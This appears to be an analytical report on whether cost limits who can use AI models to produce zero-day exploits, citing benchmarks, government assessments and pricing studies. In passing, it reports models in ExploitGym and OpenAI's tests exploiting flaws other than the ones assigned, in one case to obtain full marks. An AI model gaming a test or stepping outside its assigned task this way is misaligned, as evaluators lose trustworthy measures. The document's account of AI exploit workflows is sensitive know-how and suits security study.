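# AI-made zero-day exploits and whether cost limits who can use them

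## Zero-day exploits and the argument from cost

A zero-day exploit is an attack on a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Because the maker has had no chance to fix the flaw, every machine running the software is vulnerable, even if it is fully updated. Finding such flaws and turning them into working attacks used to take rare human skill. AI models have begun to do this work, and for that reason the American developer Anthropic limited its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026.

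How much AI-made zero-day exploits matter depends on who can use a model to make them. One view is that doing so costs so much, and is so hard to hide, that only states and rich organisations can do it. If so, defenders face fairly few adversaries and already watch most of them. Otherwise, they also face criminal gangs and perhaps individuals.

### From flaw to fix

Suppose a phone app, PhotoBox, displays pictures that people send each other. A picture can have a caption, and the app sets aside enough memory for 100 characters. The programmer forgot to make the app check that the caption fits. PhotoBox is invented, but this kind of mistake is common. It is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should forbid. For years it causes no trouble because people write short captions. Then someone sends a picture with a caption of several thousand characters.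 The app writes the extra characters over whatever is next in memory and crashes.

A crash is a nuisance, but of limited use to an attacker. If the surplus lands on the app's record of which instruction to carry out next, however, a patient attacker can choose the characters so that the phone runs the attacker's own instructions. The doctored picture is now an *exploit*: a program or input that uses a vulnerability to get a result the attacker wants. Here the result is *arbitrary code execution*, meaning that the attacker can run code of their own choosing on the target. The severity depends on how much of the machine the code can reach, so control of the whole operating system is worse than control of one app. Because nobody at the company knows about the flaw, it is a *zero-day* vulnerability and the picture is a zero-day exploit. Usage varies a little. The UK's National Cyber Security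 Centre (NCSC) published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025, and its glossary counts an exploit as a zero-day for as long as no fix is available, whether or not the maker knows about the problem.

It is easy to underestimate how hard it is to turn a crash into a working exploit. In their paper on the economics of software flaws, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) point out that many crashes give an attacker no useful control, and that an exploit that works on a test machine may still fail against a well-defended one.

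On a modern phone the doctored picture would probably fail. The operating system shuffles where things are in memory, so the attacker cannot tell what the surplus will overwrite. It also confines each app to a *sandbox*, a compartment that keeps the app from reaching the rest of the phone. The attacker therefore needs another flaw that reveals where things are in memory, and one more in the operating system that lets them escape the sandbox. A *full chain* is a series of exploits that together get past every layer of a target's protection. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same need in the core of the Linux operating system. A flaw that lets an attacker write to memory is of little use there until the attacker knows where to write, and finding that location takes a separate flaw that lets them read memory. The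 Linux chains reported in the paper combine two, three and sometimes four vulnerabilities.

A security researcher then finds the caption flaw and reports it. The company adds the missing check, perhaps a single line of code, and sends out an update. The flaw is now an *N-day*, meaning that it is public and has a fix, but attackers can still exploit it on any phone without the update. The update also helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues call the patch "a roadmap to the bug" and consider N-days more dangerous than zero-days in some ways. By May 2025, the NCSC put the usual time between disclosure and exploitation at a matter of days.

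Many real attacks never need a zero-day. Pesoli and colleagues cite a count by the security firm VulnCheck of 884 vulnerabilities first seen exploited in 2025. Attackers had used about 29% of them on or before the day the flaw was added to the public catalogue. The other 71% or so were already public before anyone was seen exploiting them. An argument about the cost of zero-days does not apply to those, because the hard part of the search has already been done for the attacker.

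### How a model searches, and who holds it

A language model is a program, trained on enormous amounts of text, that produces text, including computer code, in reply to text. It becomes an *agent* when someone runs it in a loop with tools, such as a debugger (a program for watching another program run step by step), to pursue a goal. Carlini and colleagues put a piece of software and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection, and gave the agent a short instruction to find a vulnerability. The agent reads the code, guesses where something might go wrong, runs the software to test the guess, checks the result and repeats, until it either reports that it found nothing or produces a bug report with a demonstration. To spread the effort, the researchers first had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a flaw worth finding, then started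 separate copies on the files with the highest ratings. A final copy reviewed the reports to remove trivial ones. The method depends heavily on the agent's ability to check its guesses. For errors of the PhotoBox kind, existing tools detect when a program touches memory it should not, so the agent can separate real flaws from imagined ones without a human expert. Those tools do not detect a login page that lets people in without a password, so a flaw of that kind is harder to confirm. Every pass through the loop uses *tokens*, the units of text that a model reads and writes and for which developers charge. Nobody knows in advance which run will succeed, so the cost of one exploit has to include the runs that failed.

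What a model can do depends on its *weights*, the very large set of numbers that training produces. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, distinguishes closed models from open-weight models by who has access to the weights. The developer of a *closed model* keeps them private, and customers can reach the model only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. This lets the developer use *safeguards*, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, watching for misuse and closing accounts. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model, alter it and run it on their own hardware. The developer cannot recall it or see what people do with it. The most capable models have consistently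 been closed, but AISI tested two recent open-weight models and found them only four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

### The five premises

The argument from cost runs as follows.

1. AI models can create new zero-day exploits with little human help.
2. Each exploit is expensive to produce.
3. A model able to produce them is expensive to build.
4. An attacker must build such a model, because other people's models are out of reach.
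5. Running such a model undetected takes large resources.

Therefore only well-resourced actors can mount the threat.

These premises do not form a single chain in which every link has to hold. Premise 1 makes the threat real; without it there is nothing for cost to restrict. The restriction itself can come from the price of each exploit (premise 2), from the price of a model that the attacker can get in no other way (premises 3 and 4 together), or from the price of staying hidden (premise 5). Any one of these would be enough. With C for the conclusion, the structure is:

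1 ∧ (2 ∨ (3 ∧ 4) ∨ 5) → C

That makes the argument harder to refute than it first appears. Showing that exploits have become cheap refutes only premise 2. To leave the conclusion unsupported, a critic also has to refute premise 5 and at least one of premises 3 and 4. Premise 3 doesn't support the conclusion by itself. Even if training a model is very expensive, that expense doesn't limit an attacker who can rent, steal or download a model that someone else paid for.

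Premises 2 and 3 need separate treatment because a model can be expensive to build and still produce exploits at a low average cost. If the model costs *F* to build and each exploit costs a further *c*, the average cost of *n* exploits is *F*/*n* + *c*. Building a $100 million model adds $100,000 to the cost of each exploit if it produces 1,000 of them, but only $1,000 if it produces 100,000. A large *F* still keeps people out, because an attacker who has to build the model needs the whole $100 million before producing the first exploit. If premise 4 is false, the attacker pays only *c* for each exploit.

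Before language models, premise 2 was close to common knowledge in the trade. Pesoli and colleagues describe zero-days and full chains as scarce specialist goods, and explain why. A team could spend months without finding a suitable flaw, find one that gave too little control, or build an exploit that the target's defences then neutralised, and somebody had to pay for each failure. They also warn against inferring cost from price. The price reflects scarcity, secrecy and timing as well as the work involved, so a high price for one full chain does not by itself show that the next will be expensive to make.

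Premise 5 is tied to premise 4 because how an attacker gets access to a model affects who can see it being used. An attacker who rents a closed model sends every request through the developer's machines. One who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own hardware keeps those requests out of the developer's view, but has to obtain the hardware. A critic who uses rented models to rebut premise 4 may therefore still have to answer premise 5, and both answers need to hold for the same attacker at the same time.

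The argument has two weaknesses. First, "expensive" and "well-resourced" have no fixed meaning, so each premise can be true at one level of spending and false at another. A cost of $50,000 stops a teenager but not a ransomware gang (a criminal group that locks up a victim's data and demands payment), while a cost of $50 million stops nearly everyone except states and large companies. Second, the premises cover making an exploit but not using one. An exploit is code, so its maker can sell it or a thief can copy it. High production costs therefore limit who attacks only to the extent that producers keep their exploits to themselves.

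Even if all three grounds failed, that would not prove that anyone could carry out such an attack. People might still lack something other than money, most obviously skill.

### The NCSC's assessment of January 2024

Skill was prominent in an early official version of the argument, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which the NCSC published on 24 January 2024. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and its assessments draw on classified intelligence as well as public sources. Looking two years ahead, it judged that the more sophisticated uses of AI in cyber operations were "highly likely to be restricted" to attackers with "quality training data, significant expertise (in both AI and cyber), and resources", and that the more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. It considered expertise, equipment, time and money all "currently crucial", and thought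 highly capable states were almost certainly the best placed to benefit.

This only partly matches the argument from cost. The NCSC took the opposite view to premise 1 for the near term. It expected exploit development and the search for vulnerabilities to keep relying on human experts, so any limited gain would go to attackers who were already capable. Its closest point to premises 3 and 4 was about data. It thought AI might generate malware (harmful software) that could evade security filters, but only after training on good examples of exploits, and it saw a realistic possibility that some states had large enough collections for that. It offered no judgement on premise 5, the cost of running a model unnoticed.

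Later evidence has weakened the case for emphasizing special training data. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits, and that the ability followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

The NCSC sorted attackers into three groups and estimated how much AI would help each over the two years. For making malware and exploits, it saw a realistic possibility of a gain for highly capable states. It expected a minimal gain for the middle group, made up of other capable states, companies that sell to states and organised criminals. It expected a moderate gain for novices, though "from low base", so they may still be far from able to make a zero-day exploit. The predicted benefit therefore did not rise steadily with an attacker's money.

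Two qualifications in the same assessment turned out to matter. The NCSC assumed that no significant breakthrough in AI would occur during the period, but noted that one could significantly affect zero-day development. It also saw a realistic possibility that expertise and money would matter less as better models spread. Although it had stressed the barriers, the NCSC judged that capable groups would almost certainly sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay, which would let buyers use exploits they could not make themselves.

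The NCSC's May 2025 follow-up assessment kept the core of the earlier judgement. In the near term, only highly capable states with the investment, data and expertise would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations. But the NCSC now expected most other groups to use or adapt commercial and openly published models, and judged that the release of capable open models probably lowered the barrier to building similar ones. This weakens premise 4, at least for attacks short of the most advanced. The NCSC still considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027.

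By 2026 the NCSC's language had changed. In May, The Record reported that its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had tied the growing risk of exploitation at scale to the use of AI by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", mentioning skill but not money. In December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, a title that is hard to reconcile with its earlier assumption of no breakthrough. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the NCSC attributed a surge in AI-assisted attacks since September to widely available hacking frameworks, which attackers were combining with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (people who sell unauthorised access to commercial models). The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses under attack was new, so the surge is evidence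 about the cost of exploiting known weaknesses but little evidence about who can produce a zero-day.

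## Whether a model can find and exploit an unknown flaw by itself

Premise 1 is that AI models can create new zero-day exploits with little human help. To do this, a model must both find a flaw and exploit it without an expert guiding it. Most published tests cover only part of this process, so even a perfect score on one of them would not prove the premise.

### What counts as success, and what counts as new

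Suppose someone sets a model to work on PhotoBox, the invented picture app that fails to check the length of captions. The model could succeed to any of five degrees:

1. *A reported flaw.* The model produces a report that identifies the missing check. The report may be mistaken.
2. *A reproducible crash.* The model makes a picture that crashes the app every time, so the flaw is real.
3. *Control over memory.* The picture lets the attacker read or change chosen places in the app's memory, instead of overwriting whatever happens to come next.
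4. *Arbitrary code execution.* The attacker's own code runs inside the app.
5. *A full chain.* The code also escapes the sandbox and takes over the phone.

A *control-flow hijack* falls just short of arbitrary code execution. The attacker chooses which instruction the program runs next but has not yet run their own code.

A pass-or-fail test hides most of this. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) object that existing tests of AI models count a crash as a successful exploit.

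A model might find a new flaw, combine known techniques in a new way, or invent a technique. Only the flaw has to be new for an exploit to count as a zero-day. Carlini and colleagues claim new flaws and new combinations for Mythos Preview, but not new techniques. They do not find this very reassuring, because most human attackers also reuse known methods. An invented technique would still matter, because it might defeat defences that engineers designed against known ones.

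### Exploiting flaws that are already known

Researchers can test exploit writing separately by giving the model a flaw. Carlini and colleagues did this with flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs the programs embedded in web pages. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had found these flaws, and the next version of Firefox fixed them. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced a working exploit 181 times and gained partial control of the processor in another 29 attempts.

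The difference between the models is very large, but the 181 counts successful attempts, not separate flaws. Carlini and colleagues mention in a footnote that the target was a stand-in for the Firefox process that displays a page, without the browser's process sandbox or some of its other defences. An exploit that works there might fail in the real browser, and even if it worked, the attacker would still be inside the sandbox.

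ExploitBench is a harder test of the same skill. Lee and Brumley, both of Carnegie Mellon University and the latter also of the security company Bugcrowd, collected 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome. The model gets the vulnerable source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. It has three attempts at each flaw, each with up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and one action. V8's defences stay on. The most important is the "heap sandbox", which keeps a corrupted object in a web page's program from affecting the rest of the engine's memory.

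Lee and Brumley divide progress into 16 capabilities, and a program, not a person or a model, checks each one. For example, to show that it can read memory outside the fence, an exploit must return a random number that the checker has just put there. It must do this three times in a row, with memory arranged differently each time, so it can't rely on a memorised address.

The results show how far four of the nine tested models got. Each number is how many of the 41 flaws the model took to that stage in at least one of its three attempts.

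| Model | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the fence | Got past the fence | Arbitrary code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The three models that the public could use in May 2026 triggered more than half of the flaws but almost never got past the fence. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did achieve arbitrary code execution on one flaw when Lee and Brumley ran it through OpenAI's own coding tool. Mythos Preview usually gained control inside the fence within about 40 turns and needed between 110 and 200 to finish. On the typical flaw it exploited, two of its three attempts succeeded.

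Lee and Brumley also ran a version in which the test software prompted the model to keep going or to wrap up. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of its May evaluations, combines the two versions and gives Mythos Preview a score of 21 out of 41. Government testers reported a similar result in July, when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found that the most capable models reached arbitrary code execution on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

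Scores have risen since, but developers usually quote a different measure, which is the average share of the 16 capabilities that a model demonstrates. *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*, by the security vendor Penligent, reproduces OpenAI's comparison, which gives 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 74.2% for Mythos Preview and 78% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. A model can score above 70% on this measure while running its own code on only about half of the flaws, because it also gets credit for each earlier stage.

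In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. A model gets full marks for a flaw if it achieves arbitrary code execution in at least one of five attempts, and Astra did so for all 41 flaws, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. But the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be too high because the model had probably seen some of these old flaws in training. In one task Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it used another V8 flaw that it remembered and got full marks.

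OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. *GPT-6 Astra*, by the technology company noze, reports scores of 39.0% for Astra and 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score on this test is a more believable estimate of what it can do with a flaw it has never seen. The fall from 100% doesn't measure memorisation exactly, because the newer flaws may also be harder and the two scores may account for repeated attempts differently.

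V8 is a single, unusually well-studied target. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. For each flaw, the model received an input that triggered it and had two hours to write an exploit. The exploit had to fetch a secret that only code with higher privileges could read. With the usual defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120, the older GPT-5.4 on 54 and Opus 4.6 on 15.

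The benchmark's developers estimate that 60% to 70% of the flaws in the set are exploitable, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. By that estimate, Mythos Preview exploited roughly a quarter of the exploitable flaws. Two hours may also be too little time. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still exploiting more flaws well after two hours.

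Wang and colleagues switched the defences back on and reran the tasks that each model had solved. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21 and GPT-5.4's from 54 to 3. The other models solved none. Ordinary defences stopped most of the exploits, including about 70% of the strongest model's, but an attacker may need only one that works.

In ExploitGym, models sometimes broke the rules by exploiting a different flaw from the one they were assigned. Mythos Preview did this in 69 of the 226 cases where it fetched the secret, and GPT-5.5 in 90 of 210. Usually the model had come across a more useful flaw close to the assigned one. Occasionally it dismissed the assigned flaw as useless and searched the program for another. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that models can discover flaws independently, but they acknowledge that a model may already have information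 about flaws in old versions of a program.

### Finding a new flaw and exploiting it

Tests on known flaws don't measure whether a model can find a flaw itself. Carlini and colleagues tested finding and exploiting flaws together on about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously feeds programs random input to find crashes. They ran each model once at each of the projects' roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data enters a program. They graded the worst crash each run caused on a five-level scale, from a basic crash to complete control-flow hijack.

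Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused between 150 and 175 crashes at the lowest level, about 100 at the next, and only one at the middle level. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the lowest two levels and a handful at the next two. It also completely hijacked control flow on ten separate, fully patched targets. That is only one hijack for every 700 runs, but nobody had told the model where to look. These ten results come very close to arbitrary code execution but don't prove it, because the scale ends at control-flow hijack.

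The three new flaws that Carlini and colleagues choose to describe in most detail are at lower grades:

- In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. It came from about a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in total.
- In FFmpeg, a widely used video library, it found a 16-year-old flaw that lets an attacker write a few bytes where they don't belong. Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily build an exploit from it.
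- In a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps a cloud provider's customers separate on a shared computer, it found a way for one customer's machine to write into the host's memory. The model tried to build a working exploit from this and failed.

A flaw in the operating system FreeBSD is better evidence for premise 1. Mythos Preview read hundreds of files over several hours and found a 17-year-old mistake in the part of the system that shares files over a network. It then wrote an exploit that gives anyone who can reach the server complete control of it, without a password. The researchers had asked the model to find a flaw and write exploits to help them rank the flaw's severity, and they gave it no help after that.

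This one case is enough to establish arbitrary code execution on a previously unknown flaw, and others can check it because the FreeBSD flaw is now public. The target was fairly easy by modern standards, because the protections that would normally stop this type of attack did not cover that code and FreeBSD does not randomize where its kernel sits in memory. Carlini and colleagues describe the exploit as relatively straightforward. An outside security company had also got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with a person guiding it.

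Mythos Preview had more trouble with Linux. It found several kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layered defences. Its working Linux exploits were *local*, meaning that only an attacker who can already run programs on the machine can use them to gain full control. They are dangerous as the last part of an attack, but the attacker needs another way to get in first.

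Evidence from outside Anthropic supports this. The security researcher Sean Heelan had already used two older models to write exploits for an unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.2 shows how AI can generate real-world cyber exploits*. GPT-6 Astra's task in OpenAI's test was to exploit recent, known flaws, but it found two zero-days in V8 and used them in its exploits.

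*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more useful because Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, gave the model a goal and real, current products with no planted flaws. Some of the tasks require finding a new flaw, and others can be solved with a known one. Astra solved 86 of the 226 tasks, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Astra found a new flaw in the latest release of a widely used open-source database and wrote an exploit that ran code on the server.

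Smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and transfer money, give a cleaner test of whether a model can both find and exploit a flaw. Cheng and colleagues selected 12 contracts that real attackers had robbed after the training data of every tested model ended, so no model could have read about the flaws in training. Each model had eight attempts at each contract in a simulation and had to find the flaw itself. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, taking $35 million in the simulation. Smart contracts lack the memory defences of browsers and operating systems, so the result is only weak evidence of how well a model could exploit those.

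### Full chains and new techniques

There is less evidence for full chains. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview combined four flaws in a browser exploit that escaped the sandboxes of both the browser and the operating system. They also describe a web page that lets an attacker write directly to the kernel of a visitor's machine. The model seems to have had help with the web page. It found the first flaws and built the initial exploit by itself, and the researchers then "worked with Mythos Preview to increase its severity". None of the browser flaws had a fix in April, so the researchers published no technical details.

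OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) makes a stronger claim. It reports that Astra used previously unknown flaws to build a full browser exploit chain that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. Astra also combined several new flaws in a well-defended operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. Based on these and other tests, OpenAI made Astra the first model to receive its highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical".

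Irregular reached a more modest conclusion. Astra solved none of the tasks in its hardest category, "Elite", and had no success against fully hardened targets. It did run code in the JavaScript engine of a common browser, but with the browser's sandbox off, and Irregular notes that a real attack would have needed another exploit to escape the sandbox. Both companies may be right, since "hardened" has no standard definition and they may have given the model different amounts of time and help. The successful full chains come from the developers' own tests, on products they do not name. These tests are good evidence that the strongest models can produce full chains, but weaker evidence that they can do it regularly or alone.

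No one has clearly shown that a model invented a technique. The nearest case is an exploit for a V8 flaw in ExploitBench. The public exploits for this flaw depended partly on chance, a serious drawback when an attacker may get only one try. Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time, while Astra later failed to exploit the flaw. Lee, quoted by Cheng and colleagues, had once discussed Mythos Preview's plan with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and the two had "quickly dismissed" it as too complex. Lee says nothing about the method was public. The model therefore came up with and carried out an idea that at least two human experts had considered but not pursued. However, the flaw was old and the model had the patch.

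### How much the people did

"Little human help" is the least precise part of premise 1. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. This is an anecdote, and they don't report how many nights produced nothing, but it is consistent with the FreeBSD case. People still had to choose the software and build the automated search set-up beforehand. That is ordinary engineering work, and an attacker can reuse the set-up on other targets.

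People mean different things when they say a model works by itself, and OpenAI's own wording varies. One of the two ways a model can qualify as Critical is by producing zero-day exploits for many well-defended systems "without human intervention". OpenAI's summary of what Astra can do uses the phrase "without a person guiding each step", which would still be true if a person guided some of the steps.

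Early users emphasize the human role more. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) argues that the value of these models may depend mainly on how well people direct them and check their output. That is true for a company securing its own software, which has to sort through hundreds of reports, discard the false ones and decide what to fix first. An attacker has an easier job because they can ignore any report that does not lead to a working exploit, and they can test an exploit on their own copy of the target. The need for human checking is therefore a weaker objection to premise 1 than to claims about replacing security teams.

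### Doubts about the April results

A month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, some security specialists thought the public reaction had gone too far, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Outsiders could check very little, which was one reason for caution. More than 99% of the flaws still had no fix in April, so Anthropic could not responsibly describe them. For some, it published a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from a document that can be used later to show that the document existed and has not changed. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a hash proves nothing about the document's contents until they release it.

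The size of Anthropic's claim has also attracted criticism. Carlini and colleagues wrote of "thousands" of additional flaws of high or critical severity, but experts hired by Anthropic had reviewed only 198 reports. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. The sample was not random, because Anthropic sends its reviewers the reports that look most severe. If it had been, the margin of error on the 89% would be only four or five percentage points. The agreement may not extend to the other reports, but it is more relevant to the claim about severe flaws.

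The ratings support the view that the model finds real and serious flaws and can usually judge how serious they are. They don't show how many of the thousands of flaws anyone could turn into working exploits that run arbitrary code. If critics are right that the total is inflated, Anthropic has exaggerated the scale of the problem, but premise 1 still holds, because it requires only that models can make zero-day exploits.

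Epoch AI's June review raises a better objection, about which of the model's abilities had really improved. It combined about 15 cybersecurity tests, mostly of exploit writing, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI concluded that the advance in writing exploits was real and large. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a step up over earlier models, most clearly in simulated attacks with many stages.

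It was much less sure about finding flaws. In April, 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more high and critical vulnerabilities than the 2025 average, and in May they recorded 262% more. Those months coincide with the release of Mythos Preview, but also with a surge in spending, since Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

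Two other pieces of evidence support that suspicion. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though this is only partial support because recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program without a hint. The other evidence comes from curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. Mozilla was more impressed and compared the model to elite security researchers, but it also reported no new classes of flaw.

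Whether Mythos Preview was better than its predecessors at finding flaws matters little for premise 1. If the older models were already good at it, then models could do the first half of the work before April 2026, and more people had access to models that could do it. The older models mostly could not turn a flaw in well-defended software into arbitrary code execution, and Epoch AI found the clearest jump in that ability.

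## What an exploit costs to produce, with people and with a model

Even if models can make zero-day exploits, few attackers could afford them at a million dollars each. Premise 2 is that each exploit is expensive to produce. Exploits for well-defended software were expensive before AI, and the best evidence comes from a 2017 study by RAND, an American research institute.

### What exploits cost before AI

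RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* examines 207 exploits that a private group collected between 2002 and 2016. For 159 of them, RAND could measure the time between finding the flaw and having a working exploit. The median was 22 days, and the slowest took 955. About 71% took a month or less, and 10% took more than 90 days.

BUSBY had not recorded how long it took to find the flaws, so RAND asked six teams, companies and individuals in the trade. One company's searches took about a month on average and rarely more than two months. Another company estimated that a search took two to three weeks. Preparing the test equipment and tools was often the slowest part. Researchers who found nothing usually put the product aside within three months.

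Most of the cost was therefore salaries. RAND reports that top researchers earned in the "mid-to-high six-figures". At $500,000 a year, or about $240 an hour, a month of searching and 22 days of exploit writing cost roughly $70,000. That estimate is too low because it leaves out unsuccessful work. One team told RAND that each of its researchers delivered about four fully working exploits a year, which comes to $125,000 per exploit. The same researchers also found other flaws, but many were of no use to customers. Both figures are rough, and Ablon's slides for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* list the cost of developing an exploit among the questions that need more research.

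According to RAND, the buyers were mainly governments. About two dozen companies sold exploits to the United States and its allies. Some were small firms with a handful of researchers, and others were branches of large defence contractors. The number of companies was falling, partly because consulting paid better. A firm with seven or eight top researchers might earn $1 million to $2.5 million a year from exploits, less than the $3.5 million needed to pay seven researchers $500,000 each. One company told RAND that it had lost money in 2015 but kept developing exploits as "a labor of love".

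The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the market has since become more difficult, opaque and expensive. Middlemen with government connections push up prices, and American agencies favour large contractors and insist on very high levels of accuracy, trust and stealth. A criminal gang with plenty of money might still have struggled to buy from the companies that supplied governments, because it lacked the connections.

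### Price, production cost and value

The production cost of an exploit is what its maker spends, the price is what a buyer pays, and the value is what an attacker gains by using it. These amounts can differ widely. RAND mentions that the FBI reportedly paid about $1 million for a way into a locked iPhone, which many suspect was a zero-day. RAND thinks high demand probably drove up the price, so the maker may have spent far less.

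Bounties, which software makers pay to people who report flaws, are the easiest prices to find. In 2012 Google paid a researcher known as Pinkie Pie $60,000 for a full Chrome exploit that combined two flaws, according to Chromium Blog's *Pwnium 2* (2012). By 2025 it had paid $250,000 for an escape from Chrome's sandbox, which is only part of a full exploit, according to Cimpanu's *Researcher scores $250,000 for Chrome bug* (2025). Chrome had become harder to attack, but Google also sets the bounties, so the increase does not measure how much more work an exploit took.

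Exploits for other targets earn less. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that a hacking contest in May 2026 awarded $523,000 for 24 zero-days on its first day, an average of about $22,000 each. The targets included AI databases and coding agents, which are newer and less heavily tested than Chrome.

An exploit's value depends heavily on how long it works. RAND estimated that the average exploit worked for 6.9 years before someone else discovered and published the flaw, although a quarter lasted no more than about 18 months. An intelligence agency that can use an exploit quietly for years may gain much more from it than a gang that needs it for one robbery, even though making it would cost them the same.

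Premise 2 is about production cost, which a model lowers directly for anyone who can use it. The market price falls only if enough new sellers appear or buyers start making their own exploits, so it could stay high for some time after production becomes cheap. This is another reason for the caution about prices that Pesoli and colleagues urge.

### Counting the runs that fail

To find the production cost with a model, add up all the spending on a search and divide by what it yields:

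cost per exploit = (runs × cost per run + checking + labour) ÷ working exploits

A run is one attempt by an agent, successful or not. Checking is the cost of confirming that a result is real, and labour is the time people spend choosing the target, building the set-up and guiding the agents. The formula leaves out the fixed cost of training the model.

Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic's search for flaws in OpenBSD cost under $20,000 for about a thousand runs, an average of under $20 per run. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but they warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight. Nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the cost of the discovery includes the other runs.

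Suppose each run has the same chance *p* of finding such a flaw. The expected number of runs before the first success is 1/*p*, and the chance of at least one success in *N* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a thousand, a search of a thousand runs succeeds only about 63% of the time. An attacker who wants a 95% chance needs about 3,000 runs, or $60,000 at $20 each. Even this estimate is uncertain, because one success in a thousand runs is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. The runs also examined different files, so their chances of success were not equal.

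The search produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40, each cost about $500, but findings are not exploits. The most serious flaw in the whole search, the 27-year-old one, only lets an attacker crash the machine. The search therefore yielded one useful result, for under $20,000, for someone who wants to knock a company's servers offline. It yielded nothing for someone who wants to run code on those servers, so a cost per exploit of that kind can't be calculated.

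The FFmpeg search similarly cost about $10,000 for several hundred runs and found several important flaws, though the 16-year-old one would be hard to exploit. Carlini and colleagues don't report a cost for the FreeBSD exploit, which did give an attacker full control of a server. Their figures are therefore good evidence that searching for zero-days is cheap, but they don't establish the cost of a zero-day exploit that runs an attacker's code.

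Anthropic also paid security contractors to validate reports before sending them to the software's maintainers, an expense that an attacker would not have.

### Websites and a small JavaScript engine

The cheapest known cases involve software that is easy to attack. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) is a diary by a reporter at the news site CyberScoop who had no coding experience. Otto used two free AI models to find, test and report a real flaw in six hours.

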